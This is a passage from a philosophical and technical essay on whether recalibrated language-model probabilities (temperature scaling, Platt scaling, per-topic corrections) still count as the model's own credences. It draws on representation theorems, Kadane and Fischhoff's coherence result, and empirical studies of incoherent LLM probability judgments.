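| The model is surer of the first answer than of the second | True | True |
| The gap between the first two is smaller than the gap between the last two | True | False |
| Its confidence in the first is more than 1.3 times its confidence in the third | False | True |

Only the first statement is safe under every increasing function, so on this view only statements of that kind describe the model.

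Some standard corrections, though, use more than the order of the model's confidence levels. With two options, temperature scaling multiplies every log-odds by the same constant, so the first answer's log-odds stay 2.09 times the second's. This treats log-odds as a ratio scale, with zero at a probability of 0.50. Platt scaling with a positive slope treats them as an interval scale. Isotonic regression comes closest to using only the order, although it loses some of that order when it merges levels. An analyst who trusts temperature scaling therefore assumes that the model's outputs contain more than an order.

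### One set of bets, several sets of beliefs

The philosophical argument for the view starts from preferences. A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility with a unique probability function. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The uniqueness of the probabilities does not show that they are her credences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that unless we simply assume she maximizes expected utility, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

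His example stretches and shifts the probabilities. In the version that *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through, a probability p becomes c = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. The decision rule has to change as well. Where the usual rule adds up p(E)u(E), the probability of each event times the payoff u if it happens, the new one adds up

$$c(E)\,u(E) - u(E) = 9\,p(E)\,u(E)$$

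Zynda's description multiplies every option's total by nine, so the preferences stay the same. Suppose someone whose utility is proportional to money values a ticket at exactly $80, and the ticket pays $100 if an answer is right. On the usual description, her credence that the answer is right is 0.80. On Zynda's, her degree of belief is 8.2, so the ticket scores 8.2 × 100 − 100 = 720. A certain $80, for which the degree of belief is 10, also scores 10 × 80 − 80 = 720.

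Another of the draft's examples is closer to recalibration. It applies any order-preserving transformation that keeps 0 and 1 fixed to the probabilities, then adds a "risk function" that turns the transformed numbers back into the originals before they affect a choice. Our ticket holder could then have a degree of belief of 0.95 and a cautious attitude to risk that makes her treat it as 0.80. Dividing log-odds by 2.12 has this effect and is a valid risk function. The raw and corrected numbers can thus both describe the same bettor, if the correction is treated as part of her attitude to risk instead of an adjustment made by the analyst.

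| Degree of belief that the answer is right | What else we must suppose, for the ticket to be worth $80 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Nothing |
| 8.2 | A rule that subtracts each payoff once |
| 0.95 | Caution that treats 0.95 as 0.80 |
| 0.20 | Money is worth 4 times as much to her if the answer is right, and a quarter as much if it is wrong |

Zynda proposed that the real features of degrees of belief are at most those that all the rival descriptions share. He argued that they share an order of confidence but not much else, so that degree of belief becomes "a purely ordinal notion". (The draft suggests that he may have meant "qualitative", which could include more than order, but philosophers usually take him at his word.)

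The last row of the table is a serious problem for this argument. It comes from theories in which the value of a payoff can depend on how the world turns out, and it makes the answer more likely wrong than right, so even the order isn't preserved. If every description that yields the same preferences is equally good, we can't keep the order and discard the rest. Anyone who wants to keep only the order needs a reason to reject the last row, and that reason may well rule out the third row too. Valuing money four times as much because an answer is right is at least as strange as being cautious about risk, but strangeness alone doesn't justify treating order differently from magnitude.

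### Why a shared order is not all there is

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also rejects the step from "the descriptions share only an order" to "only the order is real", using length as a comparison. We normally measure length so that putting two rods end to end adds their numbers. We could instead give a rod of x metres the number 10 to the power x, and the numbers would then multiply. The two scales share an order but not addition, yet nobody concludes that lengths have only an order, because the second scale expresses the same facts about rods in another format. Physical laws would have to be rewritten for the new scale. Hooke's law, which says that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched, becomes false if we put the new numbers into the old equation.

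The draft defends structural realism, which treats two descriptions of a bettor as equivalent if each belief and utility in one has a counterpart in the other, and the counterparts determine preferences in the same way. The description using Zynda's 8.2 passes this test, so 8.2 is 0.80 on another scale. The description of a cautious bettor with a confidence of 0.95 fails, because a risk-averse person differs psychologically from a risk-neutral one even when they buy the same tickets.

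This distinction undermines the claim that 0.95 and 0.80 are alternative labels for a model's confidence. An analyst who recalibrates a model changes the number but not her rule for using it, so she buys a $90 ticket at 0.95 and refuses it at 0.80. Both numbers are on the ordinary probability scale, so they are different probabilities, just as 95 and 80 miles per hour are different speeds. They would label the same state only if whoever used the number also changed the rule. A defender can reply that the rule belongs to the analyst and that the model may have no rule for acting on its confidence. This reply is fair, but it depends on a fact about models that is not part of the argument from preferences.

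The argument is also less damaging to the measurement of belief than to attempts to prove that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticises decision theorists for seldom separating the justification of claims about rational belief from the measurement of degrees of belief. A convention is enough for measurement, as it is when we measure length in metres.

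Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that the ordinal view leaves out how strong a person's confidence is. They replace p with 1/(1−p) − 2, which keeps the order but turns 0.95 into 18 and 0.80 into 3. If both scales describe confidence equally well, we can say that someone finds A more likely than B, but not that she finds it much more likely. We also can't say that one person is more confident of A than another is, which makes it hard to explain why one of them asserts A and the other doesn't. For language models, the ordinal view would rule out saying that post-training made a model more confident.

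They add that magnitudes of confidence seem to explain behaviour. Most people would decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the likelier alien takes longer, presumably because people's confidence in the two is so close. An ordering alone doesn't define how close two levels of confidence are. A defender of the ordering view might measure closeness by counting the propositions ranked in between, but that count depends on which propositions we include.

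### Matching an answer against a lottery

Betting prices seem to show more than an ordering, since paying $95 for a ticket differs from paying $80, but they also depend on attitude to risk, as the cautious bettor shows. A comparison with a lottery avoids this problem. Someone might choose between $100 if her answer is right and $100 if the winning ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery is numbered 1 to 80. The prizes are the same, so caution affects both options equally. If she has no preference, she considers her answer as likely to be right as one of those 80 tickets is to win, whatever number we attach to that level of confidence.

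This works with comparative confidence alone, that is, with judgments that one thing is more likely than another. Meacham and Weisberg list the classic conditions on such judgments, due to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti:

- A tautology is more likely than a contradiction.
- Nothing is more likely than a tautology or less likely than a contradiction.
- If A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C".

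Suppose the person also considers 100 lottery tickets, exactly one of which will win, and regards them as equally likely. Any probability function that fits her judgments must give each ticket 0.01. If she thinks her answer is more likely to be right than a set of 79 tickets is to include the winner, but less likely than a set of 81, its probability lies between 0.79 and 0.81. An ordering that covers enough chance events can therefore fix a number. A language model's rankings usually cover only answers to questions, so they leave the number open.

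Joyce (2009) gives similar reference points in *Accuracy and Coherence*. Someone who knows that an urn holds nine white balls and one black one might reasonably settle on 0.1 for drawing the black one. More generally, the Principal Principle holds that a person who knows an event's objective chance and nothing else relevant should have a credence equal to that chance. Joyce agrees that part of the scale is conventional, since certainty of truth could be 100 instead of 1. But he treats a credence as an estimate of a truth-value, and we judge estimates by how close they come. If an answer turns out wrong, 0.95 was a worse estimate than 0.80, and a difference in labels alone could not make it worse. Joyce also asks what a credence could mean unless the believer is committed to thinking that propositions with the same evidential profile are true with about that frequency, a commitment that ranking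 propositions by confidence does not require.

To meet this standard, a model would have to rank its answers against chance events consistently. It would have to treat the tickets as interchangeable, choose more tickets over fewer, and reach the same match with an urn or a spinner, in different wordings and with the options in either order. If the model from the opening example met these conditions and matched its 0.95 answers to 80 tickets, there would be good reason to regard the corrected number as its own, and the same would be true of the raw number if it matched them to 95.

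The comparison has to take place within one question, because a model's logits for lottery questions may be on a different scale from its logits for history questions, and raw probabilities from separate questions would then not be comparable. Even a stable match would leave doubt about whether the model has beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Experiments on thresholds, in which a model decides whether an answer is worth the risk, are relevant to the same doubt.

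### When temperature changes the order

If the numbers are labels and the order is the model's, a correction should at least leave the order alone. Temperature scaling can fail to do so when there are more than two options, for instance when the questions being compared have different numbers of them. Take one question with two options and another with four:

$$(0.50,\ 0.50) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.52,\ 0.16,\ 0.16,\ 0.16)$$

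Suppose a model gives each answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.50. On a second question, with four options, it gives the top answer 0.52 and the others 0.16 each. At T = 1, the model looks slightly surer of its answer to the second question. In the power form from Mattei and Loureiro, T = 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. The first question stays at 0.50. In the second, the roots are 0.721 for the top option and 0.4 for each of the others, so the top probability falls to 0.721/1.921, or about 0.375, and the model now looks surer of its answer to the first question. The order switches once T passes 1.07, because raising T moves each probability toward an equal share, which is 0.50 for two options and 0.25 for four.

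A defender could say that only the order of the options within each question belongs to the model, since temperature scaling doesn't change it. But then the model is never more confident in an answer to one question than in an answer to another, and people need that comparison when they use confidence to decide which answers to check. Alternatively, the defender could choose the order at T = 1, but this gives temperature 1 the special status that the view was supposed to avoid.

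A third option is to rank questions by the ratio of the top probability to the runner-up. Temperature never changes that order, because it divides the logarithm of every such ratio by T. In the example the ratios are 1 and 3.25, so the second question ranks higher at any temperature. But this ratio doesn't reflect the number of competing answers. Entropy does, and it ranks the first question as less uncertain even at T = 1. The analyst therefore chooses the order when she chooses a measure, much as she chooses a scale.

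(An analyst can avoid the reversal by taking the top probability first and applying an increasing function to that one number. The order across questions is then safe, but it is the order at whatever temperature she started from.)

### A temperature that improved discrimination

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that fitting a single temperature could improve the ordering of confidence. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on short questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. They fitted the temperature to the models' token probabilities on a calibration set, then sampled ten answers to each new question at that temperature, grouped the answers by meaning, and derived several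 measures of confidence from the groups.

The fitted temperature generally improved both calibration and discrimination. On SQuAD, where the models were already well calibrated, it mainly improved discrimination. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B when separating right answers from wrong ones by the entropy of the groups' shares.

| Questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
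| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

In these comparisons the model produced its final answer by always choosing the top token, and temperature doesn't change which token ranks first, so the improvement came from a better ordering of the same answers. When the researchers took the final answer from the most confident group instead, the SQuAD figure rose further, from 0.569 to 0.780. In one exception, on Natural Questions with groups weighted by the likelihood of their answers, a temperature of 0.5 slightly beat the fitted one, by 0.745 to 0.737.

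Temperature can change AUROC here because it acts on every token before any confidence score exists. An increasing function applied to the finished score could not. Suppose one question has a top answer at 0.60 and forty others at 0.01 each, while another question has two answers at 0.65 and 0.35. At T = 1, the second question has the more confident top answer. At T = 0.5, the first question's top answer rises to 0.99 and the second's only to 0.78, because squaring the probabilities nearly eliminates the forty small ones but leaves the 0.35 answer with a substantial share. If one strong alternative is a better sign of error than many weak ones, the new ordering separates right answers from wrong ones better.

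Counting samples can itself hide differences in confidence, even with two options. At a temperature of 0.2, an answer with a raw probability of 0.70 wins all ten samples about 87% of the time, and one at 0.95 practically always does, so the two usually tie. This effect is probably minor, since Lamb and colleagues found that discrimination for Llama on Natural Questions barely changed between 5 and 25 samples.

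Lamb and colleagues stress that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of tokens at each step, which more flexible corrections can distort. They also argue that a single temperature is less prone to overfit filler words, which may explain why it usually beat the more flexible methods. But the ranking of questions by confidence did change, and it improved because the researchers fitted the temperature to known answers. For free-form answers, then, the order of confidence is partly the analyst's work too.

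Even with two options, the order of confidence is guaranteed to stay the same only if every question gets the same correction. With the invented temperatures of 2.12 for history and 1.34 for chemistry, a history answer at 0.95 drops to 0.80 and a chemistry answer at 0.90 drops to 0.84. The chemistry answer now ranks above the history answer, though the order within each subject is unchanged.

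## Whether corrected probabilities can be coherent beliefs

Corrected probabilities for related propositions can be incoherent even when the raw ones are coherent. Suppose the model from the opening example gives each of the 20 tickets in a fair lottery a 0.05 probability of winning. Dividing the log-odds by 2.12, as before, turns each 0.05 into 0.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so the 20 probabilities should add up to 1, but the corrected ones add up to 4.

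It would not be sensible to use a temperature fitted on quiz questions to correct a model's probabilities about lottery tickets. But if the correction is a way of reading the model's credences from a distorted scale, as when a driver corrects for an inaccurate speedometer, it should work for every probability the model gives.

### A correction that changes nothing

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that no other temperature or curve would avoid the problem. Write f for the correction, so that an event with raw probability p gets f(p). The proof needs four assumptions:

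- The correction depends only on the number. Two events with the same raw probability get the same corrected probability, whatever they are about.
- The raw probabilities are coherent.
- The corrected probabilities are coherent.
- For any whole number n, there are n events that the believer considers equally likely and of which exactly one will happen.

Take n such events. Each has a raw probability of 1/n, so each gets a corrected probability of f(1/n). Exactly one will happen, so the corrected probabilities must add up to 1:

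$$n\,f(1/n) = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad f(1/n) = 1/n$$

Now take the event that one of the first k of them happens. Its raw probability is k/n and its corrected probability is f(k/n), which must equal the sum of its k parts:

$$f(k/n) = k\,f(1/n) = k/n$$

So f leaves every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged. Since f is increasing, it must also leave the irrational numbers between those fractions unchanged, so the correction doesn't alter any probability.

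Kadane and Fischhoff trace preliminary versions of the result to Seidenfeld's 1985 paper and to Kadane and Lichtenstein's 1982 report, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. Kadane and Lichtenstein also address Dawid's result that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. They show that if she gets no feedback on earlier outcomes and regards a set of events as interchangeable, she should expect to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent.

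For example, suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that an old textbook is reliable and all 1,000 of its claims are true, and a 5% chance that they are all false. She is coherent in giving each claim 0.95, even though she is certain that the share of true claims will be either 100% or 0%. A language model with fixed weights also gets no feedback between questions, so a poor calibration record doesn't prove that it is incoherent. If it is coherent but miscalibrated, an analyst would want a correction, but the theorem rules out one that depends on the original probability alone.

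### Which assumptions can go

The first assumption is the easiest to drop. Kadane and Fischhoff imagine a forecaster who predicts rain too often. When she gives rain 80% and dry weather 20%, it might be more useful to read this as 70% and 30%. If she gives rain 20% and dry weather 80% the next day, the 20% should also come down, since she overstates rain. The same shift in log-odds takes it to about 13%, which leaves 87% for dry weather. Both days' corrected numbers are coherent, but 80% becomes 70% for rain and 87% for dry weather, so the analyst had to know which event was rain. In effect, the analyst used Platt scaling with an intercept and applied it only to rain.

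Their other example is a person who gives a range that she thinks has a 50% chance of containing an unknown quantity. Overconfident people make such ranges too narrow. If hers contain the true value only 30% of the time, the probability of "inside the range" should drop from 0.50 to 0.30, and the probability of "outside the range" should rise to 0.70. A function of the stated probability alone can't make both corrections, because it must give the same output for both events. The method in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* suits this kind of case because it corrects a forecaster's complete probability distribution, using a single adjustable parameter.

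Dropping the supply of equally likely events also breaks the theorem, but this is harder to justify. Anyone who accepts a continuous distribution for some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, can cut it into as many equally likely slices as she likes. If a model faced only two-way questions, coherence would require just f(p) + f(1−p) = 1, which temperature scaling always satisfies. Three options bring the problem back. If their raw probabilities x, y and 1−x−y can take any values, then

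$$f(x) + f(y) + f(1-x-y) = 1 = f(x+y) + f(1-x-y)$$

so f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y), and the proof goes through as before.

Kadane and Fischhoff argue that the corrected probabilities must be coherent because they are frequencies. That doesn't seem to follow, because the success rates at 0.20 and at 0.40 usually come from different questions, and nothing forces one to be twice the other. An analyst who needs one number for one decision can tolerate this incoherence. One can also still hold that the model and the correction form a new forecaster, but that forecaster is then incoherent.

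### How the question is divided

Correcting a language model's probabilities can make them incoherent when events overlap or combine. Suppose two events can't both happen, and each has a raw probability of 0.20. If an analyst treats each as a yes-or-no question and applies temperature scaling with T = 2, both probabilities become 0.333. The probability that one or the other happens rises from 0.40 to 0.449, but to be coherent it would have to equal the sum of the two, 0.667.

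Applying the softmax to a whole list of options avoids this. With three options at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, T = 2 means taking square roots and rescaling them, which gives 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. These add up to 1. If the probability of any combination of options is the sum of their corrected probabilities, the result is coherent at every temperature. The theorem doesn't apply here because the rescaling uses the whole list, so an option's corrected probability depends on the other options' original probabilities as well as its own.

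The drawback is that the scaled probabilities now depend on how the options are listed. If the analyst merges the second and third options into "something else" before scaling, the raw probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and scaling leaves the first option at 0.5.

| Raw probabilities | First option at T = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.415 |
| 0.5, then five options at 0.1 | 0.309 |

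A temperature above 1 gives an outcome more total weight if the analyst splits it into several smaller ones. A temperature of 2, for example, takes the square root of each probability before renormalizing. An outcome with probability 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.707, but if it is split into two outcomes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, their weights add up to 0.995.

Any list of options can be divided further, so we can't solve the problem by correcting the finest list and getting every other probability by addition. Suppose the options are A and B, at 0.5 each, and the analyst tosses a fair coin unrelated to the question. She could list "A", "B and heads" and "B and tails", at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Scaling this list at T = 2 lowers A to 0.414. It is hard to see how a model's credence in A could depend on whether somebody tossed a coin and how she recorded the result.

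At least one released system corrects its probabilities differently depending on the number of options. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) examines Laya, a model of about 421 million parameters that chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each. Its software uses a temperature of about 1.91 for two options, 1.76 for three to five, 1.00 for six to ten, and 0.5 for eleven or more. Suppose an answer has a raw probability of 0.40 and eleven rivals share the rest equally. With all twelve options listed, the answer's corrected probability is 0.83. If the only options were "this answer" and "another one", and the raw probabilities stayed the same, the answer's corrected probability would be 0.45.

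### Credences that can't be corrected, or numbers that never were credences

On one reading, the theorem counts against the view that a correction reveals a credence. If the raw probabilities are already a coherent believer's credences, then changing each one based only on its numerical value makes them incoherent, so the corrected probabilities can't be what that believer thinks.

On the other reading, the problem lies in the raw numbers. Kadane and Fischhoff suggest that people's miscalibrated answers may not be probabilities at all, "just numeric responses elicited on probability-like scales". The answers can change depending on whether the scale has whole numbers or decimals, or whether people are asked for odds instead of probabilities. On quizzes with two possible answers per question, people tend to be overconfident when the questions are hard and underconfident when they are easy,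 plausibly because they expect to get perhaps 70% right and stay close to that figure. A correction fitted on the hard quiz would then lower people's numbers on the easy one, where they should be raised. Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that there is no unique corrected Y% for each stated X%, and that it is better to get good numbers in the first place, through prompt feedback and incentives for candour.

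The first view could still be true if the outputs are incoherent, because they could be a distorted record of coherent credences, and a correction could undo the distortion. At most one increasing correction can make the raw numbers coherent over a rich enough set of events. If two did, going from one set of corrected numbers to the other would itself be an increasing correction between two coherent sets, and by the theorem it would change nothing. An analyst could therefore look for the correction without knowing any outcomes. If it matched the correction fitted to success rates, that would be strong evidence that the corrected numbers were the model's credences all along.

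Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe a distortion that would fit this picture. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One example is

$$P(\text{rainy}) + P(\text{cold and not rainy}) - P(\text{rainy or cold}) = 0$$

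The sums missed zero in a regular way. They came out close to zero when they had as many plus signs as minus signs, too high when they had one extra plus, and higher still when they had two. Human answers show the same pattern. One theory of it, the Bayesian Sampler, assumes a coherent underlying probability θ and an average answer that lies closer to 0.5:

$$\text{average answer} = (1 - 2b)\,\theta + b$$

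With b = 0.1, underlying probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40 become 0.26, 0.26 and 0.42. The sum of the first two now exceeds the third by 0.10, which is one b, because the expression adds two probabilities and subtracts one. Subtracting 0.1 from each and dividing by 0.8 restores the underlying probabilities. This correction depends only on the number being corrected, yet it produces coherent probabilities. The theorem allows this because the raw answers were incoherent.

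It would be a poor match for the usual corrections, though, because it is a straight line, which no temperature reproduces exactly, and it moves answers away from 0.5, while correcting an overconfident model means moving them closer. The evidence for an underlying θ is also weak. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would miss zero in a similar way, and a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples behind each judgment, fits their data equally well.

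### Incoherence in recent models

Those four models are now old, and the best current ones do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven on the law of total probability. One item concerns a textile plant that may close, and reports from sources with different track records. The exact probability of closure is 0.307. One of the sources has a 0.258 chance of being careful, and closure has a probability of 0.114 if it is and 0.374 if it is careless, so

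$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. The average gap was 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. At the high end, Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap of 0.37.

For models as consistent as the best two, a correction that depends only on the number can make their answers noticeably less consistent. Applying T = 2 to the exact answers for the textile plant gives a direct probability of 0.400, while the parts imply 0.372. The correction alone creates this gap of 0.12 in log-odds, which is as large as the average for Opus. The best models are also less accurate than they are consistent. GPT's direct answers were off by 0.34 on average, four times its average gap, so it is fairly close to the coherent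 but mistaken believer in the theorem. Part of that error reflects how models translate words like "usually" into numbers. However, the consistency is partly a matter of arithmetic. All seven models were nearly exact on the synthetic items that stated every number, and their gaps were larger on items that described the evidence in words or combined several claims.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate inconsistency that depends on wording from inconsistency that persists. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's came mostly from wording, while a good part of Gemini's persisted. For most models, the persistent part varied from item to item with little common direction, so Potash concludes that it "cannot be calibrated away with a fixed correction". This is clearly true of adding a constant, but a correction curve is harder to rule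 out, because a pull toward 0.5 would also produce gaps that vary with the probabilities involved.

A correction that always maps higher probabilities to higher ones preserves their order, so if a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, the corrected probabilities will have the same error. *OptimismBench* (2026) found this error in at most 10% of English items for five recent models. But on questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity changes, it moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons.

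Negation raises a different problem. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models on 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. They asked each model whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. One model was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, whose confidence they measured both by the probability of its first token and by the number it stated.

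| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both, of 480 pairs | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

When both probabilities are below 0.5, temperature scaling keeps them there, so their sum can't reach 1. Platt scaling could raise them both, but the shift would have to differ from label to label. For the label "entailment", the sum of Qwen's first-token probabilities differed from 1 by 0.477 on average, and for "contradiction" by only about 0.11. The two Qwen rows come from the same weights but tend to err in opposite directions. This fits Kadane and Fischhoff's suspicion that the numbers depend on how they are elicited, and it means that at least one set is a poor record of whatever credences the model has.

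Jev's errors are smaller, but harder to correct than they first appear. When Jev is asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities add up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Single labels average 0.380 where coherence requires 0.333, and "either Y or Z" averages 0.624 where it requires 0.667. Moving every probability away from 0.5 would reduce both errors. But it would also spoil the average for "not X", which is the same event as "either Y or Z" and is already about right at 0.674. Li and colleagues did not test rewording in general, so some of these errors may reflect sensitivity to phrasing rather than to logic.

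Answers to different questions can also disagree because of different interpretations. Joy gave Jev and Laya 2,500 classification examples and compared the probability of each broad category with the total for the specific labels inside it. Making the two agree would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% of Laya's. For a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the specific label "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. The dataset files that label under "banking", but Jev gave "banking" 0 and put the request under "utility". Jev's answer may reflect the everyday meaning of "utility". Laya's changing temperature probably contributes to its larger disagreement, but the wording, number of options and their order also changed, so Joy could not isolate the temperature's effect.

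### Recovering coherent probabilities from internal states

If the probabilities a model states are distorted, better ones might exist inside the model. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for them in Gemma-2-9b, using questions about dice. They paired each question, such as the probability of rolling a 5, with its complement, the probability of rolling anything else. For each question, they recorded the model's embedding, a list of numbers from its final layer.

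The researchers then trained a second network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it. They also trained it to produce the embedding of the complementary question when the sign of the first number was flipped. They did not give it the true probabilities or Gemma's stated ones. Log-odds change sign when an event is swapped for its complement, so the researchers interpreted the first number as log-odds.

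On 480 new dice questions, the sum of Gemma's stated probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.137 on average. For the recovered probabilities, the average difference was 0.038, or 0.346 without the sign-flipping step. This is some evidence that the embeddings hold more orderly information than the answers do. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. This narrow kind of consistency is also easy to achieve, since dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their total reduced the difference to 0.002.

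The method also doesn't determine how large the log-odds should be, which is the most important question for recalibration. Log-odds of 0.4 and −0.4 give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying these log-odds by five gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, which also add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues set the scale themselves, with a temperature of 5, so they recovered something closer to an ordering with a midpoint than to a set of credences. They suggest adding a rule for conjunctions, that the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Together with the rule for complements, this would fix the scale, because the only increasing function that preserves both rules leaves every probability unchanged.

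## How much the correction adds and whether it carries over to new tasks

Zhu and colleagues had to choose the scale of the log-odds they recovered, so the scale came from them, not from Gemma. An analyst who fits a correction to past answers also contributes to the resulting forecast. It is fair to call the result "the same forecaster, rescaled" if that contribution is small, but a large one makes the forecast partly the analyst's.

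### The score gained by the best simple correction

One way to measure the contribution is to ask how much better the forecasts score after correction. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, define the post-processing gap as the largest drop in expected Brier score that a simple correction can achieve. A correction counts as simple if it reads nothing but the probability p, and if the amount it adds or subtracts, η(p), changes no faster than p does:

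$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2\bigr] - \min_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p-\eta(p))^2\bigr]$$

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying out the square shows that any particular η gains

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,\eta(p)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(p)^2\bigr]$$

The first term increases the gain when the correction moves in the direction of the errors, and the second reduces the gain as the move gets larger. In the running example of 2,000 questions, the best η subtracts 0.15 from probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 from those of 0.70. This lowers the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.200, a gain of 0.016.

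Błasiok and colleagues tie this gain to a relative of ECE called smooth calibration error, or smCE. It is the largest value that the average of (y−p)η(p) can take if η stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than p. In the example, η = −1 throughout gives the maximum, 0.125. They prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

The upper bound holds because the penalty for a correction's size can only reduce the gain. The lower bound comes from multiplying the η that attains the smCE by the smCE, which gives a correction that gains at least 2 smCE² − smCE² = smCE². A similar result holds for log loss if the correction acts on log-odds and changes each by at most 4.

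In the example, the lower bound is 0.0156 and the gain is barely above it. Because of the square, a visible improvement in calibration can improve the score very little. For example, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applied temperature scaling to *ForeCritic*, a model that predicts which of two machine-learning programs will do better. Its ECE fell from 0.025 to 0.016, but its log loss only fell from 0.4364 to 0.4332, and no decision changed.

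The gain is an imperfect measure of what the analyst contributed, partly because it depends on how the model's developer scaled the output. If an engineer halves every logit before release, the available gain in the example drops from 0.016 to about 0.0001, even though the model's earlier computation is unchanged.

The other weakness is that the split of credit depends on whether one counts the model or the data first. Someone with neither would give every answer a probability of 0.50 and get a Brier score of 0.250.

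| Order of counting | After the first step | After both | Credit to the data | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then data | 0.216 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| Data first, then model | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

An analyst who has only the data knows the overall success rate and predicts 0.70 every time. The data therefore account for either a third or four fifths of the improvement, depending on the order in which the data and the model's probabilities are added, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either order.

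*SanSi* (2026) compares several models that choose among listed options. As trained, their ECEs were between 0.078 and 0.119. Fitting one temperature to each model lowered all of them to between 0.022 and 0.029 but did not change AUROC. Some labelled examples were therefore enough to calibrate any of these models well, but not to improve its discrimination.

### From one temperature to a second model

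Corrections also differ in the information they use and in how much an analyst has to fit. The table orders them from those that add the least to those that add the most.

| Correction | What the analyst fits | What it reads | What it can newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | One number | The model's probabilities | Raise or lower confidence overall |
| Slope and intercept | Two numbers | The same | Move a probability across 0.50 |
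| Step function | One value per step | The same | Correct each level of confidence separately |
| A temperature per topic | One number per topic | Also the topic | Reorder answers from different topics |
| A temperature computed from each question | A small network | Also the model's internal state | Reorder answers within a topic |
| A classifier with extra features | A set of decision trees | Also facts such as the question's length | Forecast even without the model's confidence |

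The most natural place to draw a line is between the step function and a temperature per topic. The step function and the corrections before it cannot separate two answers that the model gave the same confidence, so they can only relabel the groups that the model has already formed. A temperature per topic can separate them because it adds the analyst's knowledge that the model does worse on history than on chemistry.

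Some would draw the line earlier. Ma and colleagues' fitted slope and intercept turned a raw 0.95 into 0.48, and someone whose "almost certainly true" became "slightly more likely false" would hardly recognize the opinion as her own. Others would draw it later. They could argue that a probability corrected using the model's internal state still belongs to the model, since everything the correction uses at the time of the forecast comes from the model. Similarly, if a speedometer's error depends on tyre pressure, a driver who checks the pressure before correcting the reading is still measuring her speed.

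The adaptive method of Xie and colleagues gives that defence its strongest support. They added one layer that reads a model's last internal state and sets a temperature for each token. They trained this layer on general instructions and good replies, unrelated to the test questions. On the MMLU exam, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ECE of 0.298. A single temperature fitted on the same instructions reduced this only to 0.270, but the adaptive temperatures reduced it to 0.125.

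Adaptive temperatures lowered the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.227, but the added layer may not have achieved this by identifying which questions the model was likely to get wrong. With an ECE of 0.298, a correction that used only the model's confidence and was fitted to the exam's own answers would have lowered the score by at least 0.298², or 0.089, to 0.224 or lower. The layer did no better than that, but it is impressive that it did about as well without the exam's answers.

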